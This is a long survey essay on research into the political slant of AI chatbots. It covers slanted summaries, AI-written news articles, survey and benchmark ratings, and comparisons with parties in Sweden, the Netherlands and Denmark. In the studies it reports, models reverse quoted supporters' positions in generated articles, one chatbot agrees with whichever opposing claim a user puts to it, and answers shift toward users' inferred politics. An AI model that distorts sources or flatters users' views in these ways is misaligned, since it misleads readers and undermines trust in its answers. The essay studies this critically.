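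A text can also frame an event without taking either party's side. One report on a new vaccine could focus on how many lives it may save and another on how rushed the trial was, and a left–right scale might score both as 0. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) used expert labels to measure framing in AI summaries and found raised levels even on science and public health, where readers usually expect neutral coverage. Such summaries could push readers toward one view of an event without failing any of the tests described so far.

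### What earlier tests found

Before 2025, research on AI summaries more often found a lean in one direction. *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024) tested several well-known models on 20,344 articles about abortion, gun control, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights, and found that their summaries consistently tilted toward the Democrats. The tilt was largest on gun control, where the paper's measure of the gap between the parties reached 9.49%, followed by healthcare at 6.14%.

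The models' wording also converged, with vocabulary overlapping by 55% in Democratic-leaning text and 52% in Republican-leaning text. If this is still true of newer models, switching chatbots may give a reader less variety than switching newspapers.

Huang and colleagues describe their results as in line with the 2024 findings, but the agreement is only partial. Both papers found that summaries weren't neutral, but the 2024 tilt was toward the Democrats, while most of the FairNews summaries scored further right than left. The two papers used different articles, models and scoring, so they can't show that models moved right. For the same reason, the centrist results of Kennedy and colleagues don't show that developers have removed the 2024 tilt. Showing a change over time would require testing old and new models on the same articles, with a single judge.

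Much of the recent work treats a milder summary as an improvement, but *P^3SUM* (2023) treated any change in an author's political perspective as an error. By that standard, the browsers' softening that Xia and colleagues measured would be an error. *P^3SUM* found that both language models and older summarising software struggled to preserve the author's perspective. It proposed a summariser that repeatedly checks its draft with a political classifier and adjusts the text toward the author's stance. This summariser preserved authors' views better than the language models did, but it was slower and could only be as accurate as its classifier.

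### When the model writes the article

A model that summarises news works from a journalist's text, while one that writes the story itself also chooses the quotations, their order and the headline. *Quantifying Generative Media Bias* (2024), by Trhlik and Stenetorp, was an early attempt to compare AI-written articles with real ones. Kennedy and colleagues cite it as part of a shift from asking models about their opinions to tests that more closely resemble journalism.

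*Fair or Framed?* (2025) went further by controlling the range of opinion that models had to report. The researchers collected 31,692 political statements on 31 topics, varied how many opinions were on each side, and analysed 10,850 news articles written by seven models. An even-handed writer should produce a balanced article from balanced opinions, and give a minority view less space without distorting it.

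Even when opinions were balanced, the articles were rarely neutral and leaned left. When the side a model leaned towards was outnumbered, the model gave that view more prominence than its numbers justified. When the other side was outnumbered, the model followed the majority. Larger models were no more neutral than smaller ones, as Huang and colleagues also found for summaries.

The quotations were worse. In 33% to 38% of them, depending on the model, the article changed a supporter's statement to express the opposite view, even though the instructions had explicitly ruled out distortion.

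A reader could not spot this from the article alone, and a slant score might not reflect it either. If an article quotes three supporters and three opponents but reverses the position of one person on each side, the count is still three to three, and a judge that reads only the finished text could score it as perfectly balanced.

The left lean in these articles can be consistent with the weaker slant of summaries. When a model summarizes a right-leaning article, most of its source material is right-leaning, so any political preference it has can affect only what it cuts and how it rewords the rest. When it writes a new article from a set of opinions, the same preference can affect nearly every sentence. Testing one model on both tasks, with the same topics and the same judge, would show whether this explanation is right.

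## Chatbot answers rated for slant by people and by text analysis

When a reader asks a chatbot whether the United States should abolish the death penalty, the model has no source text and chooses every argument itself. Ratings by survey respondents, a newspaper reporter and AI judges have all placed most chatbots' answers to such questions left of centre, as have word counts. The results differ on how far left the answers are and which chatbots lean most.

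### What Americans saw in the answers

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had 10,007 Americans rate the answers. The topics included transgender rights, school vouchers and birthright citizenship. Harrison explains that the researchers wanted questions like those people really ask, so they had respondents suggest their own and added some of them.

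Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) describes head-to-head comparisons in which respondents assessed the slant of different models' answers on the same topic without seeing the models' names. Respondents made 180,126 judgments, or 18 per person. Twenty-four models form 276 possible pairs, so an average pair received about 650 judgments across all topics but only about 22 on any one topic. The margin of error on the share of people who pick one model as further left is about 4 percentage points with 650 judgments and about 21 points with 22. The data are therefore much better for ranking models overall than for ranking them on a single topic, such as school vouchers.

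Paired comparisons alone don't show where the middle is, so the researchers also asked respondents whether an answer was slanted and, if so, in which direction, then averaged the replies. Zero on this scale is what respondents as a group regard as unslanted.

Respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions, and saw one widely used model's answers that way on 24. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a weaker one in seven. The Democrats' ratings are the stronger evidence, because people usually notice slant against their own side more readily than slant in its favour.

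For example, when asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition because executions deny people a second chance. It left out victims' families and the possibility that executions deter murder, and respondents rated the answer as left-leaning. A Google model gave strong arguments for both sides and noted that the states remain divided. Amazon's Nova gave an answer that scored as fairly right-leaning, according to *AI's Political Architecture*, so the models did not all lean the same way on every question.

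Some of the perceived slant could come from accurate statements that happen to suit one party. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall doubt that this explains their results, because their questions depend mostly on values that facts can't settle, and because Democrats, Republicans and independents all saw slant on many topics. They plan to check this more directly by testing answers on issues where the facts are clear.

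OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived lean, four times that of Google's, and xAI's had the second strongest. On average, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral, so any lean partisans saw in them was probably small. When the researchers repeated the exercise with the major models available in late summer 2025, xAI's Grok had become the most left-leaning, and Gemini was the only one without a noticeable left lean. Democrats saw a left lean in three of these five models.

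### Answers from models told to be neutral

The researchers also tested prompts that asked the model to take a neutral stance. Respondents saw less of a left lean in the resulting answers and rated them higher in quality. The drop in perceived slant was largest among Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models.

These answers used more words such as "balance", "complex" and "sides", so it is not entirely clear what improved. A model could add "this is a complex issue" to the same argument and sound more neutral without telling the reader anything about the other side. Google's neutral answer on the death penalty went further and argued both cases. Counting the arguments on each side, as well as the hedging words, would show how typical that was.

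In either case, a short instruction changed the rating, so results from a model tested without its company's standing instructions may not apply to the app people use. Instructions had less effect on summaries, where the fairness prompts that Huang, Maab and Yamagishi tried barely changed the tone toward the people and organisations in the articles.

### Word counts and policy advice

In an earlier (January 2025) report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, Rozado found a left lean without using human raters. Each of 20 conversational models wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics, and 15 short texts about each of 290 politicians, judges and journalists. Rozado then took 2,000 two-word phrases that one party used much more than the other in Congress between 2010 and 2022, and compared how often they appeared in the AI texts with how often each party used them.

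The comparison relies on the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a standard measure of how different two sets of frequencies are:

JSD = ½ × sum of p × log(p/m) + ½ × sum of q × log(q/m)

Here p and q are a phrase's shares in the two bodies of text, and m is their average. The result is 0 when the two sets of frequencies are identical. A model's score is its divergence from the Democrats minus its divergence from the Republicans, so a negative score means the model's vocabulary is closer to the Democrats'.

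In an invented case with only two phrases, "gun violence" and "southern border", Democrats use them in the proportion 80 to 20, Republicans 20 to 80, and a model 70 to 30. With natural logarithms, the model's divergence is about 0.01 from the Democrats and 0.13 from the Republicans, which gives a score of about −0.13.

All 20 models scored closer to the Democrats. Rozado also had GPT-4o mini label the policy recommendations, and every model's were predominantly left-leaning by its labels. GPT-4o mini generally rated the models' writing about left-of-centre public figures as warmer than their writing about right-of-centre ones. The models also scored left of centre on average on three political questionnaires.

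The policy result may be partly due to the prompts. One template was a request to discuss ways in which the US "could refine its policies" on a topic. That wording invites a list of government actions, which a judge may well read as left-leaning. A conservative who thinks the government should do less about housing would find the question harder to answer as worded.

Rozado put the four measures on a common scale and averaged them to rank the 20 models. Grok ranked as the second least biased, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the two most biased. A few months later, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's respondents rated Google's models closest to neutral and xAI's near the most slanted end. The studies used different methods and probably different versions of the models, and Rozado warns that another mix of methods might change the ranking. Both studies found a left lean, but neither ranking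 is a safe guide to choosing a chatbot.

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) updates the congressional phrases and uses them to score Reddit comments. The scores correlated only modestly with those of seven other automatic classifiers, which is a reason for caution about applying the phrase method to short chatbot answers.

### The Washington Post's 30-word test

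In June 2026 the Washington Post asked six models political questions designed by researchers. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, each model had to answer in 30 words with personalisation switched off, and a reporter recorded whether the answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

The percentages below are consistent with 30 questions per model. The last two columns show the averages defined earlier, counting a left-only answer as −1, a right-only answer as +1 and an answer with both as 0. Arya is the chatbot of Gab, a right-wing social media platform.

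| Model | Left only | Right only | Both | Mean slant | Mean distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% | −0.77 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% | −0.63 | 0.77 |
| Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% | −0.47 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% | −0.43 | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% | −0.07 | 0.07 |

Grok and Gemini have the same mean slant, and Mediaite calls them "by far the most balanced". But 73% of Grok's answers were one-sided, and these happened to be split almost evenly between left and right. A single question would probably get a one-sided answer from Grok and both sides from Gemini.

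The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 supported higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades, so on that question they were left of both the public and the reporter's midpoint. Grok gave only a right-leaning position on trans rights.

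Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory, namely that it could strengthen the economy. That answer counts as balanced under the Post's rule, but many readers would call it false balance. The Decoder also points out that the right-leaning position on some of the topics conflicts with scientific consensus or universal human rights.

### How much the instructions mattered

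*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reports an attempt to repeat the Post's test on two of the models. With the Post's instructions, the results were similar to the published ones. The author then removed the 30-word limit, and then the other instructions, including one to write at a ninth-grade level.

Finally, the author dropped questions they considered fringe. A question stayed in only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This removed the question about conquering territory, for example, because most Republicans don't support doing so.

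| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left only | Claude Opus 4.8, left only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The essay's figures imply that each model answered each of the 30 questions five times, and that the author kept 19 questions after the last step. If so, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 15 of its 95 answers about live disputes, and in 36 of its 55 answers to the 11 dropped questions. Claude gave only left-leaning arguments in 14 answers, all to dropped questions. Much of the one-sidedness that remained in longer answers therefore concerned positions that few people in either party would expect a chatbot to defend.

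A 30-word limit leaves room for about one argument, and a model that leans slightly to one side will tend to give that side's argument. Shortening an answer can therefore make it more one-sided, even though a short text has fewer chances to include a slanted phrase, as with the browser summaries. This matters for any product that answers in a sentence or two. Another instruction told the model not to give "the essay" a title. The author suspects that the word "essay" made the model more likely to argue for one side, but the difference found in a test of this idea was within the margin of error.

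But an answer can contain both sides and still favour one, so the author had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 score the answers to the 19 remaining questions more strictly. They found at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's. On a broader rating that also considered evidence, framing and final recommendations, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were left of centre, mostly by a moderate amount, while 81.1% of Claude's were even-handed.

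These judges came from the same two companies as the models they scored, which is a reason for some caution about the exact percentages. But GPT-5.6 Sol matched the Post's reporter on 178 of 180 labels, so a difference in scoring is unlikely to have caused the drop from 80%. The Post's headline figure exaggerated how often GPT-5.5 gives one-sided answers in ordinary use, but most of the model's answers still leaned left.

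### NewsBench

Questions about whether to abolish the death penalty are only loosely connected to the news. In May 2026, Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models, released NewsBench, a test that came closer to how people follow current events. The company put 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and collected 12,542 answers on politics, foreign affairs, the economy, health care, education and consumer questions. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes checking each answer for accuracy, neutrality and the quality of its sources.

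Campbell Brown, a former television anchor who later ran news at Meta, founded the company with Robbie Goldfarb, who had worked on AI trust and safety at Meta. According to Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025), it charges a monthly fee to evaluate how AI systems handle sensitive topics and supplies AI companies with experts' commentary and training data. HumanX's *Campbell Brown* also lists government contractors who face new neutrality requirements as customers. The company therefore benefits when people believe that chatbots handle the news badly. Its investors include the venture fund of Perplexity, which competes with the four companies in the test. Perplexity's own product wasn't tested.

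AI judges scored the answers using standards that Forum AI developed with experts from both parties. In *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts*, the company says it asked experts how they would assess an answer, turned their reasoning into criteria, and then watched them apply the criteria to real answers to see where the criteria failed. It adjusted the judges until they agreed with the experts' consensus 86% of the time.

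Almost a quarter of the answers failed the neutrality check. The table shows which way those failures leaned and the share of all answers that contained a factual error.

| Chatbot | Neutrality failures, all topics | Neutrality failures, elections | Answers with a factual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 16 left for each right | 92% left | 9% |
| Claude | 13 left for each right | 100% left | 41% |
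| Gemini | 5 left for each right | 90% left | 25% |
| Grok | 4 right for each left | 76% right | 43% |

The ratios, such as ChatGPT's 16 to 1, count only the answers that failed, so they can make the slant across all answers look larger than it is. If ChatGPT failed at the average rate, about 23% of its answers would lean left, between 1% and 2% would lean right, and about three-quarters would pass.

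The 86% agreement should also be compared with a baseline. If three-quarters of answers are neutral, a judge that passed every answer would agree with the experts about 75% of the time. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that ordinary language models were poor at predicting whether people would see an answer as biased. Forum AI says its adjusted judges do far better than basic models, but its experts may not see slant where the public does.

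Some neutrality failures reflected agreement with the user more than a fixed political lean. Forum AI gave each chatbot the statements "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". ChatGPT agreed with whichever one it received, while Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini discussed both statements without endorsing either. ChatGPT's two answers might have looked centrist when averaged, even though each would have repeated a user's own opinion back to them.

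The most widely quoted result is that 90% of answers about elections failed at least one of the three checks. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of election answers contained a factual error, so at least 54% had no factual error but failed on neutrality or sources. Across all topics, under 25% of answers failed on neutrality and 15% cited foreign state media. Even if no answer failed twice, those rates and the 36% would total only about 75%. Election answers must therefore have done worse than average on neutrality or sources, or the 90% includes other sourcing faults.

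The chatbots often cited odd sources. On foreign policy, 35% of answers cited at least one outlet controlled by a foreign state, and the share was 51% for ChatGPT and 44% for Grok. Claude cited Global Times, a Chinese state tabloid, when asked what form of government the United States has. Over 45% of all answers cited a commercial source such as a retailer or a consulting firm. Forum AI found that Claude and Grok had each relied on Ammo.com, a website that sells guns, when asked what liberals think of gun rules.

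Good sources didn't guarantee good answers. Claude had the best average score for source quality, but four in ten of its answers contained errors. These citations also don't show which way an answer leaned, because a Chinese state newspaper, for example, has no obvious place on the American left–right scale.

Grok's results are the hardest to reconcile. Survey respondents in 2025 rated it the most left-leaning of the major chatbots, the Post's reporter found a nearly even split, and Forum AI's judges found a lean to the right. xAI may have changed the model between these tests. The questions also changed, from what the country should do to what is happening in the news, and Grok seems to take different sides on different subjects. Any description of Grok as left-wing or right-wing should therefore specify the version, the questions and the judge.

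### The missing comparison with news coverage

None of these tests scored news coverage of the same questions on the same scale. They place most chatbots to the left of a reference point, which is what respondents regard as unslanted, the midpoint between the parties' vocabularies, or a standard applied by a reporter or a panel of experts. A chatbot could be to the left of all these points and still be to the right of most newspapers.

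Rozado scored the chatbots' texts and a million news articles on the same scale, so the 20 models and 48 outlets could be plotted on one chart. But Rozado used the articles only to confirm that the phrase method agrees with AllSides, and a model's advice on immigration policy isn't comparable with everything a newspaper prints in a year. Comparing chatbots with news outlets would require articles on the same 27 topics.

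*Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics* covers 15 countries and includes a text by a human expert for each country and topic. A second group of experts used these texts for orientation when they scored the chatbots' descriptions. Some of them also scored the experts' texts, but the study analyses only the chatbots' scores. The extra scores would have allowed a comparison between chatbots and briefings for researchers and institutions, which also differ somewhat from journalism.

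A direct test could use mostly methods from the work above. A researcher would choose, say, 50 disputed questions from a month's news, collect answers from the chatbot apps at their default settings, and draw articles on the same questions from a range of outlets in proportion to their audiences. The researcher would remove outlet names, bylines and tell-tale formatting, then show pairs of texts to equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Some pairs would contain two chatbot answers, some two articles, and some one of each, so that the Bradley–Terry model could place every text on a single scale. Raters would also say whether each text was slanted at all, which would set the scale's midpoint. Because length affects these scores, the researcher would need to repeat the test with texts of equal length.

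About 1,070 judgments would be enough to estimate, to within 3 percentage points, how often people find a chatbot's answer further left than an article. That is a manageable number, since Westwood, Grimmer and Hall collected almost 170 times as many. The number of questions would matter more, because a chatbot's lean varies from topic to topic. AI models could score many more texts than people could. When Dutta and colleagues compared five models with human ratings of television segments, the models' scores accounted for between 75% and 84% of the variation in the human ratings. The models would still need to be checked against human ratings of chatbot answers, because that comparison included no AI-written text.

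The hardest decision would be which kind of journalism to compare chatbot answers with. A wire report on an execution quotes officials and protesters but doesn't say whether the state should execute people. An explainer sets out the arguments, and an editorial argues for one side. A chatbot answer that argues for abolition would seem far to the left compared with the wire report but ordinary compared with a liberal newspaper's editorial. The right comparison depends on what the person asking would otherwise have read.

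## Chatbot positions compared with those of voters and parties

A chatbot's answer can be left of what Americans consider unslanted and still be close to the views of many voters and parties. Some researchers have therefore placed chatbots on the same scale as people or parties. Most found that chatbots fall between the centre and the centre-left, although part of that result comes from the scoring methods.

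### How chatbots nudge simulated users

*Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* (March 2026), by the Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch, tested whether conversations with chatbots push people toward or away from political extremes. According to the news site Hvylya, the analysis covered 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans. Each chatbot discussed each topic several times with simulated users. Half of these users came with no information about their politics, and the other half had personas based on real Americans' beliefs. Burn-Murdoch matched simulated users with platforms using YouGov figures on which partisans prefer which chatbot.

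Every chatbot steered users away from the most extreme positions. Grok steered them toward the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek steered them toward the centre-left by similar amounts. A conversation with one of those three would move most people slightly to the left, but it would move someone on the far left to the right.

Hvylya gives no formula for a nudge, but a simple one would produce this pattern:

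nudge = w × (b − u)

Here u is the user's starting position, b is the position the chatbot's replies favour, and w is the share of the gap between u and b that the conversation closes. Suppose b is −0.3 on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right), and w is 0.1. A user at −2 moves 0.17 to the right, a user at 0 moves 0.03 to the left, and a user at +2 moves 0.23 to the left.

Burn-Murdoch's analysis is evidence that the chatbots aren't extreme, but not that they are more moderate than newspapers. Any source between the two extremes, such as a centre-left newspaper with persuasive editorials, pulls people at both ends toward the centre. He compared the chatbots with social media, where earlier work with the same survey had shown that the radical left and right are over-represented among people who post.

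The users were also simulated, so no real person's opinion changed. A user who starts at the end of a scale can only move inward, so random scoring errors would also look like moderation.

The opinion site UnHerd called the analysis "questionable" and objected to the label "center-right" for Grok. A commenter on Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) objected to the comparison itself, because people on social media respond to politicians' messages and to each other, while a user can manipulate what a chatbot writes.

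### Six models and eight Swedish parties

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with the eight parties in Sweden's parliament before the September 2026 election. The study used 107 policy proposals, such as adopting the euro or lowering taxes. Most came from voting advice applications, which are online questionnaires that match voters with parties. The researchers combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, including essays, speeches and social media posts, and wrote three versions of each request, one neutral, one in favour of the proposal and one against it. This produced about 148,000 texts.

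Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each text from −2 (only arguments against the proposal) to +2 (only arguments for it). A model's position on a proposal is its average score under the neutral wording. The voting applications record each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2. The distance between a model and a party, which can range from 0 to 4, is the average absolute difference between their positions on the 97 proposals for which all eight parties had a recorded position. The table shows four of the parties, from left to right.

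| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral Large | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT Chat | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, the large centre-left party, but only by tiny margins. GPT was almost exactly as close to the Center Party, and Grok was almost exactly as close to the Moderates, the main centre-right party. After the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. The distances may still differ, but 97 proposals were too few to tell them apart.

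Claude was as far from the socialist Left Party as from the nationalist Sweden Democrats, and DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral were almost equally far from both. Chalmers University of Technology, which led the research, described five of the six chatbots as staying in the middle ground.

The method makes a middle position likely, partly because a party cannot score 0 on a proposal. A model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would score 0 on every proposal, so its distance from a party would depend only on how strongly the party answered. The distance would be 1 from a party that always chose "agree" or "disagree", and 2 from a party that always chose "completely agree" or "completely disagree". GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, so the ranking of parties by their distance from GPT may largely reflect which of them gave milder answers.

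Second, the models tended to support whatever proposal they received. Under the neutral wording, no model argued mainly against any proposal. Excluding Grok, the models averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, so they tended to write in favour of two reforms with opposing aims. They also leaned toward allowing prison sentences for children (+0.63) and banning burqas and niqabs in public (+0.54).

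The wording of the requests may be partly responsible, because the paper's example of a neutral request is for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which invites arguments in favour. Bruinsma and colleagues warn against treating a model's support for a proposal as political support. But if a model argues for proposals from both left and right, these cancel out and leave it at a similar distance from parties at both ends of the political spectrum.

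The comparison between models is more reliable, since they all received the same requests and the same judge scored them all. On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored +1.22 and the other five averaged about 0. Grok also took the conservative side on a third legal gender (−0.46) and on repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+1.92). This right lean fits Burn-Murdoch's result better than the 2025 ratings by American survey respondents, who saw Grok as left-leaning.

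Grok stood out for the direction of its positions and GPT for their strength. GPT's scores differed from the other models' by an average of 0.43, compared with 0.35 for Grok, because GPT so often wrote balanced text where the others argued for the proposal. All the scores depend on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers had not completed a planned check by human coders when the paper appeared in September 2026.

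### Parliamentary votes and candidate tests

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote on 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. They showed the models only the part of each motion that proposed an action, because the preambles often contain persuasive language.

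To turn votes into positions, the researchers used the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate parties on economics and on social values. They fitted a regression that predicts parties' ratings from their votes, then applied it to the models' votes. When they left out one party at a time, the regression still recovered at least 81% of the variation in the parties' ratings.

In all three countries, the models were in or near the centre-left, well away from conservative and far-right parties. In Norway they were close to the Labour Party and nearby parties on the left, and in Spain to the Socialists and two Catalan parties. In the Netherlands, the models' economic scores ran from about 4 to 6. Chen and colleagues call this centre-left because several progressive parties have similar scores, but it is also around the midpoint of the survey's 0-to-10 scale. On social values,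 the models scored 5 to 6, which is much less progressive than those parties' scores of 1 to 2.

Most of the models were small or old, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. A weak model that voted almost at random would probably land toward the middle of the map, so some of the apparent moderation could be noise. Larger models may also land in a different place. *Large Means Left* (2025), which used German political statements, found that left-leaning bias on its measure averaged 9% for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 14% for those with 32 billion, and 22% for larger ones.

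Danish researchers tested more recent models in February and March 2026, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*. They asked the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and other chatbots to respond to statements from candidate tests, which are Danish voting advice applications. The answers placed all the models at the centre or to the left of it, near the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party.

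The researchers also built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked chatbots which party each should vote for. The chatbots recommended three parties far too often: the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never gave the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats, all established parties of the centre-right or right, as a first choice. An average left–right score could hide this problem, because recommendations for the Red–Green Alliance and Liberal Alliance would offset each other even though a conservative voter would still get poor advice.

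### Which parties get mentioned

Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, measured how often search engines and chatbots mentioned politicians and parties from each part of the political spectrum, rather than the opinions in their answers. Before the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections, they asked four search engines, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot neutral questions such as "Who should I vote for". They then compared the shares of mentions with polls, the previous election and news coverage.

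The study is unusual because one of its baselines is traditional news. In Europe, the radical right's share of mentions on Google was 30 percentage points higher than its share in the polls and 17 points higher than its share of news coverage. ChatGPT also mentioned the radical right more than polls or past election results would predict, but not more than the news did. It gave the Greens more attention than most of the baselines would predict. On American issues, ChatGPT's choice of topics matched the public's priorities more closely than Google's, which heavily favoured subjects that matter more to Republicans.

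ChatGPT's attention to the radical right was therefore more in line with the press than Google's was. But the researchers didn't measure tone, so an answer that warned readers about a party counted the same as one that praised it. This could be why their results differ from those of studies that find a left lean in chatbots' opinions. The sample was also small, with 128 European answers from two chatbots in five countries, or about 13 per chatbot in each country. The ChatGPT model they used, GPT-4o, had no web access.

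### Why Europe's results look more centrist

The party system explains some of the contrast with the United States. Suppose a chatbot's answers score −0.3 on a left-right scale from −2 to +2. In a country with only two parties, at −1 and +1, the chatbot is closer to the left one, so a researcher may report that it sides with that party. In a country with parties at −1.6, −0.5, +0.4 and +1.5, the same chatbot is closest to the centre-left party, fairly close to the centre-right one and far from both extremes, so a researcher may report that it is in the middle.

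Bruinsma and colleagues adapted their method from IssueBench, a set of writing requests that one of them, Paul Röttger, had developed with another team. They note that when that team ran a similar test on American politics, all the models came out closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. Because the tasks were similar, the difference between the Swedish and American results is probably due partly to the countries' politics. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that Sweden is generally further left, for example on taxes and welfare. An answer that defends tax-funded health care takes a side in the American debate but is hardly any closer to one Swedish party than to another.

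Results also depend on what the model is asked to do. When it is asked for an essay on someone else's proposal, as in Sweden, it can argue for one side's idea in one essay and the other side's in another. The Americans who rated chatbots' answers read replies to direct questions, such as whether to abolish the death penalty, where the model had to choose what to argue. Counting mentions doesn't test how a model responds to either task, because it ignores the arguments.

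The baselines differ too. American raters judged each answer against their own sense of what is unslanted, the European researchers measured distances from parties, and Burn-Murdoch compared positions with survey responses. The conclusions are more alike than they sound, because the same answers could be nearest to the Social Democrats, on the centre-left, and mildly left-leaning to American readers.

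### When the chatbot knows the user's politics

Models tend to agree with the people they talk to, so a chatbot that steers an anonymous user toward moderate views may not do so once it knows the user's politics. Burn-Murdoch tested this using simulated users with personas. He reports that even when the chatbots knew users' leanings, their replies to hardline partisans on both sides steered them away from extreme beliefs, on average.

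Explicit instructions can override any such pull, so a partisan who wants a one-sided text can easily get one. In the Swedish study, 83% to 93% of the texts, depending on the model, argued for the proposal when the request called it a good idea, and at least 97% argued against it when the request called it a bad idea.

The effect of users only mentioning who they are is less clear. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, put 573 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. They asked each question in 22 ways, some of which began with a statement such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". The models gave 16 million answers in total, according to Kulp (2025) in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*.

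Cen and colleagues measured the effect of these statements by turning each answer into an embedding and calculating the distance between answers to different versions of the same question. All the models' answers changed depending on what users said about themselves. Gemini's changed the most, followed by Claude's and then GPT's.

But the distance doesn't measure whether an answer moved left or right. An answer that opened with "As a Democrat, you may care about" and then gave the usual facts would differ from the standard answer without being further left. Gemini's lead may also be partly noise, because the version tested, Gemini 1.0 Pro, gave answers to the same question that varied more from day to day than those of some other models. The study is good evidence that a user's identity changes the text, but it doesn't show whether the new text is more partisan. All the models tested predate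 July 2024.

In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) tested how ChatGPT's answers changed when it was given a user's political opinions. They gave ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, four opinions typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, without naming a party. In one version of the test they entered the opinions as custom instructions, and in the other they discussed them with ChatGPT until it stored them in its memory. They then asked eight questions in new conversations and compared the answers with those from an account that had given no opinions.

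The answers moved toward each user's apparent politics, even on subjects the user had never raised. When the Republican user with custom instructions asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT's suggestions included finishing border barriers and supporting local school choice. The Democratic user's list included automatic voter registration and clean energy. None of the four opinions concerned immigration, so ChatGPT evidently inferred a wider set of views from them.

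The user's politics had less effect on news. When the researchers asked for three news articles from March 2025, the selection varied a lot from day to day but showed no relationship to the user's politics. Answers about climate change were also similar for all users.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also measured word overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. The answers for the user with no stated opinions overlapped by an average of 0.31 to 0.32 with the Democratic user's and 0.25 to 0.26 with the Republican user's. They take this as a sign that ChatGPT leans left by default.

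In the study's own table, the Republican user's answers under custom instructions and under memory overlapped by only 0.23, slightly less than Republican and Democratic answers did (0.24 to 0.25). Chance and formatting therefore affected the wording at least as much as politics did. With one answer to most questions, the measure can't separate these influences. The border and voter-registration answers are better evidence of a political shift than the overlap scores.

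These results don't contradict Burn-Murdoch's, because an answer can move toward a user's politics and still be less extreme than the user. Let m be the position of the chatbot's default answer and k the share of the distance to the user that it covers once it knows the user's politics:

answer = m + k × (u − m)

Suppose m is −0.3 and k is 0.5. A user at +2 gets an answer at +0.85, and a user at −2 gets one at −1.15. Each answer is more moderate than the user's own position, so both could have a moderating effect. But the answers are 2 points apart, whereas without personalisation both users would have read the same one. The more a chatbot adapts to its users, the weaker the argument that it moderates public debate by giving everyone the same model to consult.

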